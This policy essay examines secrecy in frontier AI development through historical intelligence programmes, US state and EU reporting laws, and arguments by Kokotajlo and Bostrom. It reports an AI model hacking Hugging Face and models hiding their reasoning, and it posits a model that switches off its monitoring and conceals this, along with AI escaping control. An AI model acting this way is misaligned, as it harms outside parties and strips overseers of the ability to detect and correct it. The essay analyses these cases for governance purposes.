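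The government had an operational reason to keep the Colossus codebreaking machines secret after the war. The BBC's *How GCHQ built on a colossal secret* reports that workers destroyed the plans and broke up eight of the ten machines, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept two to go on breaking codes. According to The Record, details of the machines' purpose stayed secret until 2000, 57 years after the first one ran, when GCHQ released a 1945 internal report on how codebreakers had used them. Much of the archive is still closed.

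### Public-key cryptography

With ordinary encryption, the sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related way to agree on a key in 1974.

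GCHQ kept all of this secret, but outside researchers soon discovered the idea independently. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in 1976, and three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a method much like Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ finally disclosed its own work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then anyone could buy software that used the technique, so the disclosure revealed only who had thought of it first.

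Grimes's model does not account for independent discovery, which a low leak rate does not prevent. GCHQ kept its role in inventing public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but researchers elsewhere discovered the method independently after about six.

### CORONA and the National Reconnaissance Office

CORONA was the CIA's first successful photographic satellite programme. The satellites dropped capsules of exposed film, which aircraft caught in mid-air. Richelson's *Out of the Black* reports that the programme produced its first results after a launch on 18 August 1960. Officials described the launches as part of a scientific programme called Discoverer. The last CORONA satellite flew in 1972, and President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 photographs from it and two related programmes in February 1995.

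The Soviet Union could track the CORONA satellites and had a good idea of what they were for, so the programme's purpose was much less secret than its method and results. President Carter publicly acknowledged in 1978 that the United States used photographic satellites. By 1995 the Cold War was over, the cameras were obsolete, and environmental scientists wanted the photographs as a record of how the land had changed.

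The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) managed such satellites. According to Richelson (2000), it was created in 1961, and the Defense Department acknowledged it in September 1992. Martin Faga, who ran the NRO, and Robert Gates, the director of central intelligence, had recommended acknowledging it. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that some officials had long argued for more openness about satellites. They thought openness would make the satellites seem less like espionage and preserve the credibility of the classification system. Others worried about the Soviet reaction.

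The NRO's existence had leaked many times before the government announced it in 1992, though no leak forced the announcement. The Black Vault's *History of NRO Security Breaches, January 7, 1974* (2020) reproduces an internal review of numerous press mentions of the agency. Readers of those articles could have learned that the NRO existed at least 18 years before the government admitted it. In Grimes's model, the secret would have failed with the first article, but in practice it became an open secret.

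### Projects with far fewer people

Grimes thought that successful conspiracies last mainly because few people know about them, not because their members are unusually discreet. If automation lets a project do the same work with a hundredth of the staff, its risk of exposure should be much lower. The plain Poisson model gives these chances of exposure over five years, using his lowest and highest leak rates.

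| People who know | 4.09 in a million | 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 1% | 46% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |

At the higher leak rate, cutting the staff from 5,000 to 50 reduces the risk of exposure from near certain to small. Finishing sooner also lowers the risk, which in the model depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A team of 50 that finishes and announces a project in one year runs a fifth of the risk it would run if the project took five years.

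But p may not stay the same as N falls. The managers of a small team can choose its members carefully, pay them well and watch them closely. Each member also knows that there would be few other suspects after a leak. On the other hand, it is hard to compartmentalise a project among 50 people who each supervise a large part of it. Any one of them could give a journalist a fuller account, with documents, than a typical Oak Ridge worker could have given. A single source without documents would be easier to dismiss, especially if no colleagues would confirm the story.

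How long a project stays secret also depends on the people it needs outside the core team. Fifty researchers using automated systems may still rely on thousands of builders, electricians and chip suppliers, who know that a large site exists even if they do not know its purpose. In that case, automation would do more to hide what the project had achieved than to hide that it existed.

AI agents can also expose a secret, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Grimes's formula counts only people, so it gives the same risk of exposure for a project with 50 employees and 10,000 AI agents as for one with 50 employees and no agents.

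## Disclosure to legislatures, regulators and auditors only

The people who run a secret programme can also disclose it only to a limited body, such as a legislative committee, regulator or auditor. This restricted disclosure is meant to let somebody independent check whether the programme is lawful, safe and worth its cost, without informing rivals as a public account would.

Telling a small group about a secret programme adds little risk of exposure. At the higher of Grimes's leak rates, 245 in a million per person per year, eight legislators who know a secret for ten years have about a 2% chance of exposing it. All 535 members of Congress would have a 73% chance. Legislators may leak far more often than the FBI staff on whom that rate is based, but the comparison helps to explain why officials prefer to brief only a legislature's leaders.

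Restricted disclosure can fail in three ways. Suppose a minister tells a legislative committee about a secret code-breaking machine. If he leaves out that it also reads citizens' letters, the committee knows too little to oversee it. If he mentions the letters but forbids members to consult an engineer, they cannot judge his claim that the machine has to read them. If they work out that his claim is wrong but he needs neither their votes nor funding they control, they cannot act.

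### Special access programmes

The Pentagon's special access programmes have tighter rules than ordinary classified work. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the Secretary of Defense to report on them to Congress's defence committees by 1 March each year. The report gives the total amount requested for the coming year and, for each programme in the budget, a brief description, the main milestones and the cost so far.

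The defence committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both chambers and their defence subcommittees, according to the legal reference site PolicyRisk. The department cannot start a new programme until it has notified them and 30 days have passed. This gives members a chance to object before the department has spent much on the programme. Objecting is harder once thousands of people work on it.

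The Secretary can waive the reporting requirements for particular information if including it would harm national security. The U.S. Code requires him to decide this case by case and to give the missing information and his reasons to the chairman and senior minority member of each defence committee. Programmes handled this way are called waived programmes. The four full committees have eight such leaders, or at most twelve if subcommittees are counted. Roosevelt's officials briefed a similar number of legislators, seven, in 1944, although they were not following a law of this kind.

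A parallel section of the U.S. Code covers special access programmes at the agency that makes American nuclear weapons. The agency's head can waive both the 30-day wait and the required contents of a report, but must still inform the committee leaders.

Even a full briefing is of limited use to a legislator who has to assess it alone. In July 2003 Vice-President Dick Cheney briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, on a programme in which the NSA monitored some Americans' international communications without warrants. This was an intelligence programme with its own briefing rules, but the restrictions were similar. In a handwritten letter, Rockefeller told Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a copy of the letter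 in a sealed envelope, and the public did not learn of the programme until the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

Members who understand a secret programme can question officials in closed session and try to cut its funds or attach conditions to them. The leaders of the appropriations committees are well placed to do this. Other members have to persuade colleagues who may not know the programme exists, and for a waived programme they cannot explain why they object.

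The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives members of Congress one way to make secrets public, by protecting them from prosecution for what they say in the course of legislative business. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read into a subcommittee's record parts of the secret Vietnam War study that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause covered the reading but not his arrangements to have the study published privately. A chamber can still punish its own members, and a member who reveals a secret is unlikely to be given much more secret information.

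Most members who object stop short of revealing the secret. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said that it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, but he could not contradict Clapper without disclosing this. The public learned of the collection in June from Snowden's files.

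### The gap before release

AI companies have no equivalent of the annual report to the defence committees. Until recently, most outside checks on a model took place at its release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued that this leaves out internal deployment, the period when only the company that developed a model can use it and when the model may matter most.

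Apollo's researchers reasoned that an AI company has a strong incentive to use its best model for its own research first, because a model that helps build its successor faster gives the company a growing lead. Such a model would need access to the company's code, computers and experiments. If it had goals its developers did not intend, it could use that access to escape their control or to pass those goals on to later models. If it worked exactly as intended, the company could become extremely powerful before any government noticed. The researchers proposed that companies extend their safety rules to internal use, limit what internal models may do, set up an oversight board and share selected information with governments. They also noted that other industries already face regulation before they sell anything, and gave the example of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

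The Hugging Face intrusion later confirmed one premise of the argument, that a model could harm outsiders before its release. It is much weaker evidence for the rest, which depends on how much models speed up research and how long a company could hide the results.

### California's SB 53

California has partly closed this gap. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing.

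A catastrophic risk, in this law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
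- evade the control of its developer or user

The summaries are confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The state learns from them that a company is using a powerful model internally, which it would not otherwise know. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law gives Cal OES no power to test the model. The law requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but not the internal-use summaries. Cal OES is better known for dealing with earthquakes and wildfires than for evaluating AI, though its computer security unit lists the duty on its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

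SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone is injured or killed, or if a catastrophic risk results in harm. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

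The break-in at Hugging Face therefore did not qualify. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considered the omission a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill before signing SB 53. OpenAI then asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

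Large developers publish a safety framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each model they release. They can black out trade secrets in both. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual count of incidents, without company names, in a report to the legislature and governor. It may also pass individual incident reports to legislators, but the law does not mention sharing the internal-use summaries with them.

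Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

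### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version shares some of California's key definitions but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, which can write further rules. IRMI, an insurance reference publisher, notes that each report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

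Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must also identify themselves and their owners to the department before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, and that they help pay for the scheme. The department therefore has money to hire people who can judge what developers disclose to it. But legislators removed outside audits and whistleblower protection from the final text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

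*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect in 2027, but its audit and safety framework requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The version that legislators passed requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Incidents involving unreleased models can count, because the law defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model contributes to.

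*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that an Illinois auditor will check whether a company has followed its own standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass while a stricter competitor fails. The audit can still catch a company that publishes a strict framework and ignores it, which an agency that reads only the company's summaries would probably miss.

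### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power than any of the state laws, but it applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must assess the risks of such models and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it and fine the company.

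A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Developers who sign it agree to give the AI Office a detailed safety report on a new model around the time of release, and to report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. They publish summaries only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

According to the Act's preamble, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to write the software behind its public chatbot would have trouble claiming this exemption. A company that used it only to design the model's successor would have a better case, and this use worried Apollo's researchers most.

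### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised:

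- controls to monitor their models
- an internal team to check those controls
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from both

The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to unreleased models. But the auditor and the internal team report to the company's own board, and the companies did not promise to share the findings with the government or the public. There is no penalty for breaking the agreement. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so clean audits of two companies may not be comparable.

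On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies will hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The federal government expects direct access to some models under the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June. An earlier draft of the order asked for access 90 days before release instead of 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework was confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter urging Trump to release it. Until he does, outsiders cannot check what officials ask for when they review the models.

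| Instrument | Does it cover internal use? | Who receives incident reports, and when | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Yes, with summaries every three months | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Safety framework, reports on released models, anonymous totals | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes, for incidents | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Safety framework and reports on models | $1 million, then $3 million |
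| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, for incidents | Emergency agency and attorney general, 72 hours | Safety practices | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Only in part | AI Office, 2 to 15 days under the code | Summaries where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Yes | The company's own board, no deadline | Nothing required | None |

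Congress had not replaced the state laws by early December 2026. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). An earlier draft would have given licensed auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, now wants stricter state laws to remain in force if it passes (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

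Committees can also demand information. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming chairs' promises to investigate AI companies. A subpoena can force a company to hand over test results, but it is much more useful against a shallow secret, whose existence is known, than a deep one.

### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

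Official reports depend on the company describing its own model honestly, so lawmakers have also tried to protect employees who contradict their employer. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager, and from punishing those who do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

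If such an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings, update the employee every month on the investigation and report to their directors every quarter. A director whom the employee has accused does not receive the quarterly reports.

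SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains a model and notices something alarming may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, but a dangerous model does not necessarily break the law. SB 53 also does not protect employees who talk to journalists, so it would not have helped those who spoke to Axios in November.

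Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law also creates confidential channels and protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety. Europe's general whistleblower rules, which now cover breaches of the AI Act, go further in that they can protect a person who tells the public, for example when there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to respond.

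Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and examine its models during development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies accept them and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could learn of a dangerous result on the day it appeared and would understand it better than most officials, so would do well on the first two tests. How well the evaluator does on the third depends on the contract. If it allows the evaluator to warn a regulator without the company's permission, the arrangement could work much like an inspection. An evaluator who may speak only to the company's managers has little more power than Rockefeller had with his sealed envelope. A company that pays its evaluators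 and can dismiss them also has some influence over what they write, even if it never uses that influence.

### A dangerous result on Monday

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 a large American developer tests an unreleased model on a simulated network and finds that it can plan and carry out an attack on a hospital's computers without help. The company already uses the model for its own research. It has signed the Accord and the European code, and it sent its latest internal-use summary to California on Friday 29 January.

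The internal safety team learns of the result that day, as would an embedded evaluator. The board committee and the external auditor learn of it when the team next reports to them. The company does not have to send any state an incident report, because these laws do not count a capability that appears in a test as an incident. If the company assesses the risk from using the model internally, California's Office of Emergency Services gets a summary at the end of April. The AI Office may know that the model exists if the company plans to sell it in Europe, but the company does not have to send the office the safety report until around the time of release.

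Suppose that on Tuesday, during ordinary research work, the model switches off part of its monitoring and hides the change from the staff, who discover it the same day. If the company decides that this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, it must report the incident.

| Audience | Result of Monday's test | Tuesday's deception |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Monday | Tuesday |
| Board committee and auditor | When the team next reports | When the team next reports |
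| New York and Illinois authorities | No incident report | Friday 5 February |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | End of April, if the company makes an assessment | Wednesday 17 February |
| EU AI Office | Around the time of release in Europe | Within days if the Act covers this use; otherwise no duty |
| Federal reviewers | 30 days before release, if the company takes part | The same |
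| Public | Day of release | Day of release |

California's reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the deception, so the company has nothing to report while the model goes undetected. The company is also the first to judge how serious the deception is, and by Wednesday it may reasonably believe it has fixed the problem. A safety employee who disagrees could contact California's attorney general that afternoon with legal protection.

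If the company plans to release the model on 1 June, federal reviewers should get access by 2 May, and Californians can read a summary of its risk assessments on the day of release. If the company decides the model is too dangerous to sell and keeps using it for research, the public may never see such a summary. California's annual report could later count the deception as one incident in an anonymous total.

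## The argument against building powerful AI in secret

Under current rules, a company could train a model far more capable than any on sale and use it for months before the public heard of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, argued against doing this with AGI (artificial general intelligence) in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, skill and job, so a system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but ran a company worse than the best executives would not qualify.

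His argument has four main premises:

1. If a company builds AGI, its leaders will by default keep it secret for some months.
2. During those months only a few dozen people will judge whether the system is safe, and a similarly small group will decide what to do about their concerns.
3. So small a group is likely to misjudge the system or abuse the power it gives them.
4. The main foreign rival will find out anyway.

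The first three premises imply that secrecy is dangerous, but openness could still be worse. Kokotajlo needs the fourth premise to answer people who accept the danger but think openness would help a hostile government even more.

### How long companies keep capabilities secret

Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about it. GPT-4 fits this range. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing the model in 2023, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

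There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before their release. Companies rarely publish the date a model first showed an ability, so outsiders usually cannot calculate how long the ability stayed internal.

Some capabilities became public much faster than Kokotajlo's guess would suggest, although the models stayed unreleased. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. The Associated Press reported that he had found the proof five days earlier, though the model may have had the ability for longer. Companies have good commercial reasons to announce such a proof. The public learned within weeks about the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, but only because of the break-in.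 The claims that models hid their reasoning in tests came from unnamed employees.

This pattern counts against Kokotajlo's prediction that leaders would hide their best systems altogether. It weakens his conclusion less, because the public could hear about a model's proofs without knowing whether the model deceives its developers.

Kokotajlo expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer than earlier capabilities because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. They could also use AGI to do much of their research, so they would need fewer people than Google needed for Maven or Dragonfly. He acknowledged that he would be wrong if AGI had to learn from millions of customer conversations, which would be hard to conceal. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave interviewers a clear answer, a small sample, half expected companies to keep models internal if they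 were capable of AI research, and only four expected public release. One of the 20 suggested a plausible way to do this, in which a company would keep its largest model internal and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

### A few dozen judges

Kokotajlo thought a few dozen people would judge AGI's safety, in groups such as OpenAI's Preparedness team. Only the company's leaders and a few officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. Some decisions would be technical, such as whether a well-behaved model was only pretending, and others would be political, such as whether the system should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed.

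He expected the company to bring in the White House early. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it might see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak the secret.

By late 2026 more outsiders had some role, through state reporting laws and the companies' promises to accept embedded evaluators, but this does not necessarily mean that many more people could judge the evidence. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the group's first exercise inside a company. Only one METR employee took part, and for three weeks he could not give his manager any hint of how it was going. When METR later compiled a report on several companies, only a small group of its staff could discuss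 all the evidence until the companies finished their redactions, which took months. Colleagues who then saw it raised many new considerations.

### Error and abuse

A small group of experts can get an important question right. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, and a few colleagues calculated that it would not. Kokotajlo expected similar arguments about AGI to rely less on calculation and more on speculation. He pointed out that SpaceX could simulate its Starship rocket using well-understood physics, yet its test flights still failed in unexpected ways. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting which goals a large AI system will acquire in training.

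He was most worried about failures that an AI system tries to prevent people from noticing or correcting. One such failure could be catastrophic if people had given the system wide access to their computers. He also gave rough probabilities for how the system might turn out, but they add up to only 95% and their numbering does not match his list of outcomes, so they are little help in assessing the risk.

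More reviewers would improve the chances of finding a hidden flaw in a model. If each reviewer had an independent 1% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one would notice it is about 26% with 30 reviewers and 95% with 300. Kokotajlo thought openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The gain would be smaller if the extra reviewers shared the same blind spots or had worse access. The people in charge would also have to pick out the real warning from many false ones.

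Kokotajlo feared that developers might misuse even a system that did exactly what they wanted, including by taking over the government. How far they could go would depend partly on how much compute they controlled. Well-meaning leaders might also be tempted to misuse it. For example, they could fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid it.

Openness would leave the decisions with this group, as Kokotajlo conceded, but it would let legislators, courts and voters see what the group was doing while they could still resist. This would help only if they were willing and able to act on what they learned.

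### What the rival already knows

Kokotajlo expected the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI project even if the American public did not. He cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

Harris and Harris (2025) support his claim but draw a very different lesson from it. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the firm Gladstone AI, they interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers, and wrote that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. They also noted that American agencies do not spy on American companies, so China may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does.

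The public evidence is weaker than "almost certainly" suggests. Harris and Harris cite a phishing campaign against OpenAI employees and a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. These cases show that spies try and sometimes succeed, but not that they are inside every laboratory.

Relying on poor security is also a weakness in the argument, because the companies could improve their security and secrecy might then work. Kokotajlo's best answer is that some secrets are much harder to protect than others. A company can restrict a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) to very few people, but hundreds of employees may need to know roughly what the model can do. Learning that AGI exists does not tell a spy how to build it, and Kokotajlo wanted the public to know only about its existence, its abilities and the case for its safety.

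### Theft, sabotage and racing

The case for secrecy starts with the risk that someone will steal a model's weights. The weights may fill several terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy them, and a thief can then run the model without repeating the training. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five security levels that researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed for protecting weights. The lowest protects against amateur hackers. The highest protects against state organisations with more than 1,000 staff, which may spend years recruiting insiders, tampering with hardware and analysing a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

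National security professionals described a plausible sequence to Harris and Harris. An American laboratory comes noticeably close to superintelligence, and Chinese agents steal what they need to reproduce its work. The agents then sabotage the laboratory in ways that look like ordinary faults, while Chinese companies finish building superintelligence. If the laboratory announced that it had reached AGI, the agents would know exactly when to act. Proper defences could take years to build, so secrecy may be the only protection in the meantime.

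Publicity could also make rivals work harder. Kokotajlo once opposed openness for this reason, but he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. The Navier–Stokes episode suggests otherwise, since a rumour of rivals' progress was enough to make OpenAI take up the problem. OpenAI may have only moved effort from other work, but a government that learned its rival had AGI could both redirect effort and increase the total.

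These arguments justify strict secrecy about weights and methods much better than they justify secrecy about everything. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full weights, so only small groups would need to work in isolation. Harris and Harris also wanted democratic accountability and a system like the chain of command for nuclear weapons to stop any one person or group from controlling superintelligence unchecked.

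### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had analysed the racing problem in more detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when AI laboratories published much of their work. He mostly used "openness" to mean promptly releasing code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same methods, the leading developer has less of an advantage and may no longer be able to pause.

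In Bostrom's example, a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. With a nine-month lead over its nearest competitor, the developer can do the work and still be three months ahead. If openness has cut its lead to two months, it will finish four months behind. A tight race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

Harris and Harris's evidence weakens the argument that secrecy gives a developer time to pause. They wrote that the United States would have no lead until it secured its laboratories. If a rival can steal each advance, a secretive developer doesn't have the time it thinks it has.

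Bostrom saw advantages in openness too. It would make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, and it would let outsiders work on safety. He thought outsiders were especially useful there because developers can more easily deceive themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities. A system that cannot do a task fails visibly, but one with a hidden flaw may seem fine for a long time. He therefore assessed different kinds of openness separately.

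| What a developer discloses | Bostrom's assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code, algorithms and science | Risky near the arrival of advanced AI, less so earlier | Makes the race closer |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders can help |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and reduces pressure to cut corners |

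Kokotajlo's position is close to this. He did not propose giving away the weights, and he wanted outsiders to examine safety work and the decisions behind it. The two positions differ mainly over capabilities. Kokotajlo is much more confident that publishing them would do more good than harm.

### Can citizens consent to a secret?

Kokotajlo objected to secret development on ethical grounds as well as safety grounds. Political theorists have long debated a similar problem with state secrets. Citizens cannot meaningfully consent to a policy if the government withholds the facts they need to judge it. But if voters could debate which of a rival's codes their government was reading, the rival would change them. Dennis Thompson set out this dilemma in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), writing that for some policies "the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen, *Secrecy and Democratic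 Decisions*, 2009).

According to Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson thought a democracy could justify keeping a secret if it was necessary, or if the government was open about the fact that it was keeping one. He and Amy Gutmann proposed a more precise rule, under which a government may hide the details of a policy but must disclose the policy itself and the fact that its details are secret. Citizens can then decide in advance whether they approve, and can review the details afterwards. In the terms used for other secret programmes, the rule permits shallow secrets but not deep ones.

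In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), Sagar doubted that the rule would restrain a determined government. Merely admitting that some secrets exist can do harm, and the executive usually judges how much, which Sagar compared to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Officials may also give reasons too general for anyone to assess. For decades American governments refused to publish even the total intelligence budget.

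Suppose a government decides to build AGI in the salt mine. It announces the project, its cost, who may give orders to the system and when the legislature must approve the system's use. It keeps the weights, training methods and security arrangements secret. This satisfies the rule, and voters who dislike the project can object before it succeeds.

If the project produced AGI in March and officials waited until December to announce it, they could claim that success was a detail of a policy the public had already approved. But for nine months, voters would not know that the decisions they had discussed in theory now had to be made. To prevent this, the government would have to commit in advance to announcing particular results by a fixed deadline.

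Sagar's objection is weaker for AGI than for code-breaking, because AGI would still work if everyone knew it existed. Some of its abilities, such as breaking into a particular rival's computers, would have to stay secret. But officials would also be judging the danger of theft and of an AI race, and they might prefer silence for their own reasons.

Those who kept a project secret could argue that the threat was too serious for ordinary accountability. A post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2026) describes this as a form of threshold deontology, the view that moral duties hold until the consequences of obeying them become bad enough. In a secret project, the same people who wanted the secrecy would decide whether the threat had crossed that threshold.

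The other half of Gutmann and Thompson's rule, review after the event, may fail completely. Voters can end a bad surveillance programme once they discover it, but they may be unable to end an AI programme if the system has escaped control or its owners have used it to entrench themselves.

A private company does not need voters' consent to develop a product, so Thompson's dilemma applies less directly to it. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company's internal use of AI helps determine which systems everyone else later gets, and how soon. If a company's secret work could affect the whole population in this way, the public has a stronger claim to know about it than about an ordinary trade secret.

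### Publishing scores and safety cases

Kokotajlo proposed that AI companies publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, and that governments back this up with reporting rules. Once a model passed a set score, its developer would publish its best internal results on every important capability test. The developer would also publish a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the model does not endanger the public, and let employees criticise the safety case openly without asking permission.

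Scores and safety cases need not reveal weights or training methods, so companies give up relatively little by disclosing them. Scores show what a model can do, but not whether anyone should trust it. A safety case addresses whether the model should be trusted, but outsiders can check it only if they have enough information. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, therefore recommended that companies disclose how they use their internal models, how they protect against the risks and who makes decisions, as well as what the models can do. Companies could publish some of this and report the rest confidentially to regulators.

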